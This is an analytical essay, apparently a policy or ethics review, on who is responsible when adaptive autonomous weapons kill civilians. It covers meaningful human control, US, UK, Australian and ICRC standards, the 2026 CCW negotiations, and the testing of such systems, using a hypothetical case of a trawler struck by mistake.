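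Wood (2024) similarly maintains that, despite the talk of autonomy, someone will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. This is persuasive as long as the commander knows roughly the risk he is imposing. Himmelreich discusses only control, deliberately leaving knowledge aside. If a hidden fault had raised the true chance to 1 in 10 and no reasonable test would have found it, the commander controlled a risk he did not know about. He would still owe the families an explanation, which Himmelreich counts as one aspect of responsibility, but that is different from deserving blame.

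### Spreading responsibility or accepting it in advance

Luciano Floridi (2016) considers harms that arise when many people and programs each do something harmless. He proposes that everyone whose action helped cause the harm should bear full responsibility, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to exempt them. He models this partly on how engineers train a neural network, by sending an error back through all the connections that contributed to it, and partly on strict liability, under which a company can owe damages without having been careless.

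Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command is already a suitable network for distributing responsibility, with each level limiting what the next may do. Responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions can then fall on its creators and on civilian and military superiors.

Floridi's proposal covers unforeseeable behaviour because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen it. It also gives everyone involved a reason to look for problems. But it doesn't show that anyone deserved blame for the trawler, and a mechanic who did nothing wrong could reasonably resent bearing full responsibility for four deaths. When two hundred people are responsible, each may also assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

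Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) propose that a person take a "moral gambit". According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), this means that an armed force may use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for any of the weapon's actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* suggests that someone similarly take responsibility for a machine's decisions about whether to go to war.

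People sometimes take responsibility without being at fault. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although the official inquiry later did not blame the government for the invasion. His resignation meant something because he was senior and gave up a great deal.

A captain who signs a form because her promotion depends on it has less freedom than Carrington had, and may not understand the software she is vouching for. Her signature would make it easy to blame her, but it would not make her guilty. The gambit is worthless unless the person who accepts responsibility has the power to refuse deployment and faces a penalty they would feel. Even then, accepting the consequences of an unforeseeable failure does not put that person at fault for it.

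### How often is a failure unforeseeable?

Everybody involved should have foreseen that the software would misread some trawlers, even if nobody foresaw that it would misread this one, with its crane folded at an odd angle. An organisation can prepare for a kind of mistake without predicting each instance.

Past incidents suggest that many mistakes are of familiar kinds. Devitt cites an American study that sorted more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm into twelve pathways. She also cites the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces often call deaths accidents when their own rules, training and procedures made those deaths likely. If the same sort of accident keeps happening, the people who could have changed the procedure are responsible for not doing so.

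This leaves a responsibility gap, though a much smaller one than Sparrow feared, at least for present systems. A learning system could change in service in a way that passed every sensible check, and a team that had taken all reasonable care could still kill somebody. In that case, it seems more honest to say that nobody was to blame than to find a person to punish. The state would still owe the victim's family an investigation, and probably money.

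### Blame, guilt, command and compensation

The word "responsible" can refer to a state's legal liability, an individual's criminal guilt or a person's moral blame, so the three are easy to confuse. A state can owe compensation when no individual has committed a crime, and a person can deserve severe moral blame without having broken any law.

| Kind of responsibility | Who bears it | What it usually requires | After the strike on the trawler |
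| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral blame | Anyone involved | A contribution to the harm, and fault | Possibly the procurer or commander more than the operator |
| Criminal guilt | An individual | A crime, normally with intent or knowledge | Unlikely for an honest mistake |
| Command responsibility | A commander | Subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | None if no subordinate committed a crime |
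| Duty to compensate | The state | A breach of the law of war by its forces | Owed if, for example, precautions were inadequate |

An operator who mistakes a trawler for an attack craft does not intend to attack civilians, so a war crimes prosecution would probably fail. Some national laws punish negligent killing, but prosecutors would have to show that she fell well below the standard expected of someone in her position.

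In criminal law, the doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable only for crimes committed by their forces, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it cannot have a guilty mind. If the patrol software kills civilians without any person having acted criminally, the doctrine does not apply. The commander could still be guilty of a separate crime, for example if he sent the aircraft out knowing that it would attack fishing boats. Himmelreich quotes the US Army's much broader rule that commanders are responsible for everything their command does, but that rule is a standard of military duty.

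In 2015, an American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people. The military disciplined some of those involved but decided that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It also paid families about $6,000 for each death as a gesture of condolence, or roughly $250,000 in total.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is criminally guilty. This would help families who could not prove what an operator or programmer had been thinking. But payments as small as those in Kunduz would give an air force little reason to pay for a second operator, and compensation would not show families who made the fatal decision.

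### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisation behind it.

Devitt applies the idea to an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software kept reclassifying her. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, then as "other" at 1.5 seconds. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The test driver, who had been looking at her phone, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

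Uber had made the car less sensitive to hazards because frequent alerts distracted drivers. In 2017 it had also cut the crew from two people to one, so the driver had nobody to talk to for hundreds of miles. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Devitt incorrectly writes that a judge held the driver solely liable.

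The driver is a less sympathetic example than Elish's term suggests, since she could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, so she could deserve some blame and still have taken far more than her share.

Kunduz is also a mixed case. According to the account Devitt quotes, twelve of the sixteen personnel involved received punishments such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. They included a general and the aircrew. But when Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible, it never got an answer.

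### How outsiders share out the blame

Experiments suggest that the public would often, but not always, blame the human. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

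Mads Arnestad and colleagues (2024) found that people blame a human more for a machine's mistake if the machine has a manual mode, even when the human had no time to use it. On the strait patrol, a veto that the operator cannot use in twenty seconds gives her little control but could greatly increase the blame she receives.

Other results are less bleak for operators. Louis Longin and colleagues (2023) asked 940 people about drivers with different warning systems. Participants treated an AI assistant, but not a simple mechanical warning device, as partly responsible for what happened, even though they described both as mere tools.

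Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) asked participants about a missile strike on terrorists that would endanger a child, where cancelling the strike would risk an attack. Seventy-two per cent were comfortable morally judging an AI that made the choice, and 51 per cent were comfortable judging an autonomous drone. More than 80 per cent of these people thought that launching the missile was the right choice, whether a human pilot or a machine made it. But they blamed pilots and machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

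That leaves 28 per cent who would not judge the AI and 49 per cent who would not judge the drone. Some of them may look for a human to blame, although the experiment does not show this. All these participants read short descriptions of invented cases, whereas a court martial hears evidence for weeks and might find out about the missing second operator.

### Finding out before anyone dies

Commanders often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill on purpose, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked apples", who mean well but work in conditions that leave them unfairly blamed or blaming themselves. She thinks armed forces should look for such conditions before they deploy a system.

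One of Devitt's tools extends the critical decision method, in which researchers interview someone step by step about a hard decision. She adds questions about responsibility, agency and capability. Interviewers would ask when the person felt responsible, when they stopped feeling free to apply their own considerations, and what made the difference. They would combine the answers with existing measures of how well the person understood the situation.

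Suppose ten operators fly the strait patrol in a simulator, and eight say they felt responsible when they approved the strike but no longer felt able to judge it once the software began labelling boats. The air force would then know, before any real patrol, that it was asking operators to answer for decisions they could not properly make. It could give them more time or make someone else answerable.

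Asking these questions seems useful and easy, but Devitt proposes them without reporting a trial. The answers also measure how operators feel, which may not match their actual capability or responsibility. A complacent operator may feel fully capable, and a conscientious one may feel responsible for things she could not have changed. If the air force kept the answers, a prosecutor might later use an operator's confident remarks against her, so she would need some assurance that this could not happen.

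Her other tool comes from workplace safety. The Centre for Work Health and Safety in New South Wales, Australia, developed a scorecard for the risks that AI poses to workers. It covers the human condition, worker safety and oversight, at each stage from the first idea to everyday use. Devitt suggests military versions of its risks:

- After a trial without incidents, people relax their checks on a targeting tool.
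- Staff use software outside its purpose, as when a tool meant to warn of passing civilians selects everyone in an area as a target.
- Operators lose skills because the machine does most of the work.
- Nobody has a way to check the machine's recommendations before passing them on.

The scorecard treats a badly designed job as a hazard, like an unguarded saw, so it puts the duty to act on the employer rather than the worker who gets hurt. It also draws attention to stressful combinations, since demanding work does more harm when people have little control over it, as when software sets an operator's pace.

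Devitt accepts that workplace safety rules have limited force in war. But in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), which concerned British soldiers killed in Iraq, the UK Supreme Court said that a breach of the duty of care would be easier to establish for training and equipment decisions made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks. The court let the claims proceed without deciding whether the ministry was liable. This duty protects soldiers, so the trawler's crew would need a different legal route.

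### What the operator may suffer

An operator who learns that she has killed four fishermen may suffer moral injury, the psychological harm that soldiers can experience when they feel their conduct in war has compromised them ethically. This can happen even if nobody else blames her. She may also feel betrayed by the people who put her in that position.

Some operators instead become detached and stop feeling responsible for what the machine recommends. This is more comfortable for them but puts everyone else in more danger. Devitt treats detachment and moral injury as opposite vices with moral engagement between them, much as Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and recklessness.

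She uses the term "extreme moral witness" for an operator who experiences a target's humanity so intensely that harming the person challenges the operator's own moral beliefs. This can result from doing the job well, because checking that a target is lawful may mean watching someone closely, perhaps with his children, before approving his death.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and we would think less of him if he did not. Some distress after the trawler's sinking is therefore a sign that the operator understands what happened. The distress becomes an injury when she cannot recover from it, or takes on guilt that belongs to the people who designed her job.

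Devitt stresses that most drone pilots suffer neither post-traumatic stress disorder nor moral injury, and cites a 2019 air force study that found the disorder in 6.15 per cent of drone pilots. She also cites research that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews than among pilots of crewed aircraft. But Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared 709 American drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental health diagnoses after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments.

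These figures may be too low, because a pilot who reports symptoms can lose permission to fly. They also measure post-traumatic stress disorder, which is distinct from moral injury, in pilots who flew aircraft by remote control instead of supervising software that recommended targets. It is still largely a guess whether working with such software would make operators more detached, more distressed or neither.

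Devitt suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing material each operator sees, as it does for some social media moderators, or divide it among a team. After a strike, this could spare people needless suffering, provided someone still examines the damage and learns from it. Before a strike, it would be dangerous, because software that hid a target's children to protect the operator would also hide her best reason to refuse.

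### Is this the wrong question?

Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote the argument about systematic killing, thinks debates about responsible military AI no longer focus on what matters. In her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 28 September 2026), she objects to asking what would make instruments of violence legally compliant. She would instead ask whether our present actions are "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

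Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. Being responsible means answering to other people, including those harmed by force, and treating them as humans instead of data points. Designing a system to satisfy the law can leave out this responsibility, because lawful acts are not always ethical. Schwarz (2025) had already argued in *On the new demise of ethics* that ethics was disappearing from armed forces that treat AI as basic infrastructure.

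Related work explains why she connects compliance with more violence. Carnegie Council's introduction to an interview with her describes a military technology industry that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons. E-International Relations' *The Fetish of Force* (2025) draws on her earlier book to argue that calling weapons "instruments" reassures people that they can control the weapons, which makes building more easier to justify.

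The strait patrol shows how this could happen. Suppose that after the trawler's sinking, the air force investigates thoroughly, compensates the families and adds a second operator. The chance of a wrongful strike falls from 1 in 200 patrols to 1 in 1,000. The government is reassured and increases patrols from 400 a year to 4,000. The expected number of wrongful strikes rises from two a year to four, even though each patrol is safer and someone is held accountable for each mistake.

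The best answer to Schwarz is that her question cannot replace the question of who is responsible, which the trawlermen's families need answered now, whatever happens to war in general. A country under attack may also have no peaceful option. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) agrees with her that technical compliance is not the same as ethics, but holds that every option available to leaders causes some harm. If better software would have recognised the trawler, someone also has to answer for deciding not to use it.

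An inquiry into responsibility can also include Schwarz's question. Before buying the system, the procurer could be required to estimate how many more patrols it would lead to, and ministers to defend that number in public. This works less well when several states each buy more armed aircraft because their rivals have done so. Each official might be able to defend their own purchase, and an inquiry into any one of them would not find the person who had made war more likely.

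## How much human control is required

Hardly any government says it wants weapons beyond human control. Even Russia, which opposes new rules on autonomous weapons, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that human control helps ensure that these weapons comply with the law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States disagree about what counts as control and when somebody must have it. Whether the people running the strait patrol, or anyone else, controlled the strike on the trawler depends on the standard used.

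### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is a disputed standard that requires humans to have enough knowledge, time and power to determine a use of force. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) note that more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. The phrase probably spread easily because people could support it while disagreeing about what it meant.

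In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, made the best-known attempt to define meaningful human control. They adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if they would have responded to a good reason to do something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines together, and set two conditions for control.

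- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: what the system does can be traced to at least one person, in its design or use, who is able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

To test tracking, we introduce a fact that would give the commander a reason to hold fire and see whether the system holds fire. If a ferry sails into the search area and the weapon attacks anyway, the weapon fails the test, even if someone pressed a button to approve the attack. Control in this sense does not require a person to operate the system directly, since a car that brakes for a child its driver has not seen tracks the driver's reasons better than the driver does.

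Under tracing, the person responsible for an outcome may have acted long before it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he crashes, but we trace the crash to his decision to drink before driving.

The strait patrol's handover rule does badly on tracking because it responds only to the operator's workload. The patrol has a person label boats to avoid killing fishermen, yet the rule would hand labelling to the software as readily in thick fog as in clear weather.

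Tracing is harder to assess because the person who understands the system may change during the mission. Before the handover, the operator knows why each boat has its label. Afterwards, the developer knows how the software labels boats but not how many trawlers use this strait, while the commander knows about the trawlers but may not understand the software. If he doesn't, neither of them fully understands the risk. Briefing the commander thoroughly on what he is sending out could satisfy the tracing condition, but it would not help the operator, who would still have only twenty seconds and no picture of the situation. Tracing therefore does more to identify who is accountable for a mistake than to prevent it.

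The theory also does not specify whose reasons the system should track. The commander may put protecting the supply ship above almost everything else, while the operator worries more about the fishing boats. Limiting the condition to "relevant moral reasons" rules out the reasons of a commander who wants to massacre civilians, but it does not settle an honest disagreement about how much risk to accept.

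### Leaving every moral decision to humans

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO propose a simpler rule for teams. Humans must be able to make all the moral decisions and machines must make none, although a machine may carry out a moral decision that a person made earlier.

Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a guided torpedo. When it hits a ship, it carries out a decision that people made before launching it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship is a less clear case. An uncrewed vessel ordered to "neutralize" any contact it classifies as a threat is less clear still, because it has to interpret what counts as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary between these cases, and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom the machine has.

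One way to make that judgement would be to give the same order to several competent officers and see whether they pick the same targets. They would all pick the same ship if the order named it, but they might disagree about half the boats if it told them to attack "threatening boats". A machine given the second order would be deciding which boats were threatening, which its commander had not specified.

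The rule also requires that humans have enough time and information to decide. The operator's approval of the trawler strike fails this requirement, so it does not count as control under the team version of meaningful control, even though a human gave it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues accept adaptive autonomy in principle and want the division of tasks to change when circumstances demand it. Under their view, the software in the strait could take over route planning but not labelling, because they rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and the label "attack craft" influences whether the operator approves a strike. Their rule would forbid handing over labelling even if a human still approved every shot.

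Taken literally, though, the rule forbids too much. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including safety and privacy. They treat movement as a task a machine may do alone, but an aircraft that takes a slow route may arrive too late to photograph a boat, leaving the operator to decide without a picture. Almost everything a patrol aircraft does could affect someone's safety in this way.

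A more workable version would let a machine influence a moral decision if a person has a real chance to check and correct its input before anyone gets hurt. The software could then label boats when the operator has time to open the camera picture, but not when the operator is rushed. The standard would also depend on how well people check, and experiments on human checking give no reliable estimate of how well they do so in combat.

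### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense set its own standard in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each target.

The American government explained the wording in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. It said that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and mission, and that judgement over the use of force is different from manual control of a weapon. A commander who picks a guided missile because it is less likely to hit a nearby house exercises judgement, even though nobody steers the missile.

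This distinction is sensible, but "appropriate" is so flexible that a violation would be hard to prove. An official could call the strait handover appropriate because the commander approved the rule, the operator approved the strike and the software was better than a tired human at labelling boats.

The directive's procedures were more demanding than the phrase. Weapons had to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, a protection that neither philosophical account provides. Some weapons were exempt, such as supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defence could waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

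But the directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that the United States is pushing to deploy fully autonomous weapons, while a senior special operations officer urged care to ensure that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it". Such a push would not in itself breach the directive's 2023 wording.

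### Control over a weapon's whole life

Australia told the UN experts in 2019 that it controls weapons through a system of nine stages, which start long before an attack and end after it. The table applies these stages to the strait patrol.

| Stage | What people would need to settle |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Legal and policy framework | What uses of force the law and the government permit |
| 2. Design and development | Whether the software may label boats, and when |
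| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | How often it mistakes trawlers for attack craft |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Whether the air force accepts the system, and what operators must learn |
| 5. Selection before deployment | Whether it suits a strait full of fishing boats |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Where it may operate, for how long and against what |
| 7. Certification and training before deployment | Whether this crew is ready for this mission |
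| 8. Strategic and military controls on force | Who may approve a strike, and under what rules |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Why the trawler sank, and what has to change |

Spreading control in this way reflects how armed forces already work. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides military decisions into 24 stages, from the choice to go to war to the attack itself, and conclude that no single person makes the moral decision. They distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, exercised during it. People have more time to think when they exercise control in advance, but they know less about the situation than they would in real time, when they may have no time to use what they know. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute.

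Critics worry that a state could cite eight careful stages yet have nobody in control when the weapon fires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group raised this issue in 2025 when he asked whether humans could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and attacks a target.

How much human control is required depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose each stage catches half of the problems visible at that stage. If the software's trouble with trawlers is visible at six stages before the attack, the chance that it gets past all six is about 1.6 per cent. But a ferry that arrives ten minutes after launch is visible only at the moment of attack, so the chance of missing it is 50 per cent, and adding stages to the design process would not lower that chance.

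Earlier decisions also become less reliable as time passes. If *q* is the chance in any minute that something happens which would change the commander's mind, the chance that his decision is still sound after *t* minutes is:

(1 − *q*)ᵗ

Let *q* be the chance, in any given minute, that events change so that a commander would no longer give the same order. If *q* is 1 per cent in a strait, there is only a 55 per cent chance that he would still give the order an hour after launch. To be 95 per cent sure, he has to limit the authorisation to about five minutes. In an empty desert where *q* is 0.01 per cent, the same standard would allow about eight and a half hours. These figures are invented, and real events do not arrive at a steady rate, but a commander who cannot even estimate *q* has little basis for authorising attacks in advance.

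Human control across a weapon's life cycle can be enough for a strike on a radar in the desert. In a busy strait, it would be enough only if the authorisation expired within minutes, or if somebody watched the target and could call off the attack. Adaptive autonomy makes this harder because it tends to shift work to the machine when many things are happening, which is when an earlier decision is most likely to be out of date.

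### Limits on what the weapon may attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies less on describing a human's role. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains its concern that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that leave too much of this uncertain.

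ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. One would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, including any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The other would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

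The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests mostly on practical risks rather than dignity. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Criminals and armed groups might also acquire them, and police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

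The restriction to objects that are military by nature addresses the risk that a target's status will change before the strike. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning is a military target while it does so. If it is carrying ordinary passengers again by the afternoon, an autonomous weapon that still has it on a target list may kill them. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between the order and the strike.

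A warship in the strait is military by nature, but a fishing boat with a rocket launcher on deck is a target only because of how someone is using it. If the air force stopped requiring the operator's approval, the ICRC's rule would therefore forbid the aircraft from attacking the converted boat, even if the software had identified it correctly. The rule would sometimes protect an attacker, but it would also protect the trawlers, because the aircraft could not attack small boats just because the software had classified them as dangerous.

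The standards so far compare as follows.

| Standard | Main demand | The strait patrol during the rush |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking and tracing | The system responds to human reasons, and somebody who can understand it is answerable | Fails on tracking, and on tracing unless the commander knows the software's limits |
| Humans make all moral decisions | Machines only carry out moral decisions that people have made | Fails, because the software's label shapes the decision to fire |
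| US directive, 2023 version | "Appropriate" judgement, with testing and senior approval | Could pass |
| Australia's nine stages | People set controls before, during and after use | Depends on the limits at stages 6 and 8 |
| ICRC | Predictable effects, no targeting of people, only objects military by nature | The two added rules apply only if the aircraft can fire without approval |

None of them requires a human to approve every attack. A government that always required such approval would be stricter than the Red Cross in that one respect, but its forces could still sink the trawler.

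### Britain and the argument from adversaries

In mid-2026 British officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the *Financial Times* that Britain's adversaries would have no scruples about leaving humans out, Semafor reports.

Britain's written policy was less strict than that requirement suggests. Since 2022 it has called for human involvement appropriate to the context, a phrase almost as flexible as the American one. The defence ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. In May, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that Britain must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek account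 of his *Financial Times* interview, reports that he claimed this was consistent with official policy.

He may have been right about the wording, since a policy that lets context decide how much human involvement is appropriate could allow very little in an emergency. His remarks are harder to reconcile with what Britain had recently told a UN body. According to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, the government denied having, or planning to develop, autonomous weapons that operate outside human supervision. Britain's government has since changed, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new one has "doubled down" on military AI.

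Carns argues that an enemy that lets machines choose targets will act faster and keep fighting when jamming cuts its radio links. A force that waits for human approval may lose to it, and losing to an aggressor could be much worse for civilians than a few mistaken strikes. Van Diggelen and colleagues take this concern seriously and warn that a poorly defined ban could impose irresponsible restrictions on the countries that obey it.

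The moral reply is that a country's duties to civilians do not depend on how its enemy behaves. The trawler's crew did not design the enemy's drones and cannot make the enemy show restraint. If the enemy's misconduct cancelled an air force's duties to them, it would also excuse shelling hospitals once the enemy had shelled one. Under the law of war, most protections still bind one side after the other has violated them.

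This reply refutes the claim that an enemy's lack of scruples releases us from our own. It does not fully answer the claim about speed, because the duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, and a fast enemy can make human approval impossible. But speed justifies bypassing the operator at most when she has too little time to decide. Suppose the patrol meets 100 possible attackers in a year, and she has at least a minute to decide in 90 cases. Speed is no reason to bypass her in those 90. In the other ten, the air force could still deploy a second operator, keep the patrol further out or let a gun fire automatically at missiles. It would need to consider letting software choose among boats with people aboard only if all of these failed.

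Jamming strengthens the argument for autonomy but also makes it riskier to act on. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones mistakenly hit an oil facility in Latvia, an ally, and TecnoAndroid mentions Russian interference with their autonomous systems as a possible explanation. If that is correct, jamming made autonomy less reliable as well as more attractive.

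An enemy's conduct is a better reason to seek a shared rule on human control than to abandon one's own. If each side would keep humans in control as long as the other did, both could gain from an agreement. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because an aircraft that needs human approval to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove the requirement overnight.

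### The experts' text of September 2026

Governments have been discussing such an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

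The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. The report also requires that people be able to understand the use and likely effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

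The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, had instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new order matters if "human" now describes only the judgement, because a state could then argue that software may provide some of the control. This reading may be too suspicious. The UN also produces its transcripts by automatic speech recognition, so the new order could be a transcription error, but the chair and the Turkish delegate both used it. Support for the word "meaningful" had already weakened in the negotiations. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a fringe event at the September session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

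According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, Türkiye's delegate said that the clause's references to control set no new legal standard and do not demand constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, a machine may perform autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. This reading would not guarantee that anyone could intervene later.

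The chair's explanation of what counts as an autonomous weapon is more helpful to anyone who wants a firm line. He distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen and a category within which the machine finds its own targets. "Those three boats heading for the supply ship" are a specific group, while "any attack craft in the strait" is a category. A weapon that can carry out an order to attack such a category without further human involvement falls within the definition.

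Delegations removed a good deal to reach consensus. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript records why the chair deleted a paragraph that Austria says concerned manufacturing and other issues. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. The ICRC had already complained that the July draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Austria later said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

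### Two more years to "elaborate"

The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, a binding addition to the convention. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

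In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 a year later. According to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules by November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Britain had said in September that it wanted a new mandate with broad support, and China wanted one acceptable to all. Russia had asked for a forum for further discussion and for states to decide for themselves what form human control should take.

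At the conference, which ended on 21 November, states agreed to spend two years working to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, describes how the wording changed. A text on the screen at about two o'clock no longer contained a promise of a treaty, but it still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text during the week, whereas Reuters puts more emphasis on Russia's opposition.

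The agreement did not rule out a treaty. The experts may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, a path that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called "still open", Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It also reminded governments that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument. Under the convention's consensus rule, any state can still block a binding text in 2028.

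Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the convention. Governments agreed bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 that way, without waiting for the largest military powers, most of which stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons could define human control more strictly if it did not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. Members might also leave when they felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty since 2025, citing the danger from Russia, which never joined it.

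## How an adaptive system is shown to be fit for use

An air force that wanted to fly the strait patrol would first have to show that the system works, whatever governments agree about human control. Engineers use the term assurance for justified confidence, based on recorded evidence, that a system will behave as required in its intended use. For an adaptive system, that evidence has to cover the software, the handover rule and the overloaded operator, and it has to remain valid after the next update.

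### Thirty thousand clean trials

In traditional testing, engineers list every condition in which the system will operate and the correct response to each, then check the system's behaviour against that list. Devitt and colleagues note that for AI this list is "intractably large", so engineers cannot write out all the requirements.

Suppose testers describe a scene in the strait by twelve features, such as the light, the haze and the number of boats, and allow six values for each. That gives 6¹² scenes, or about 2.2 billion. A simulator that ran one scene a second would take 69 years to run them all. The scenes would still leave out anything the testers had not thought of, such as a trawler with its crane folded at an odd angle.

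Sampling avoids the need for a complete list. Testers pick scenes at random from the conditions the patrol will meet and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

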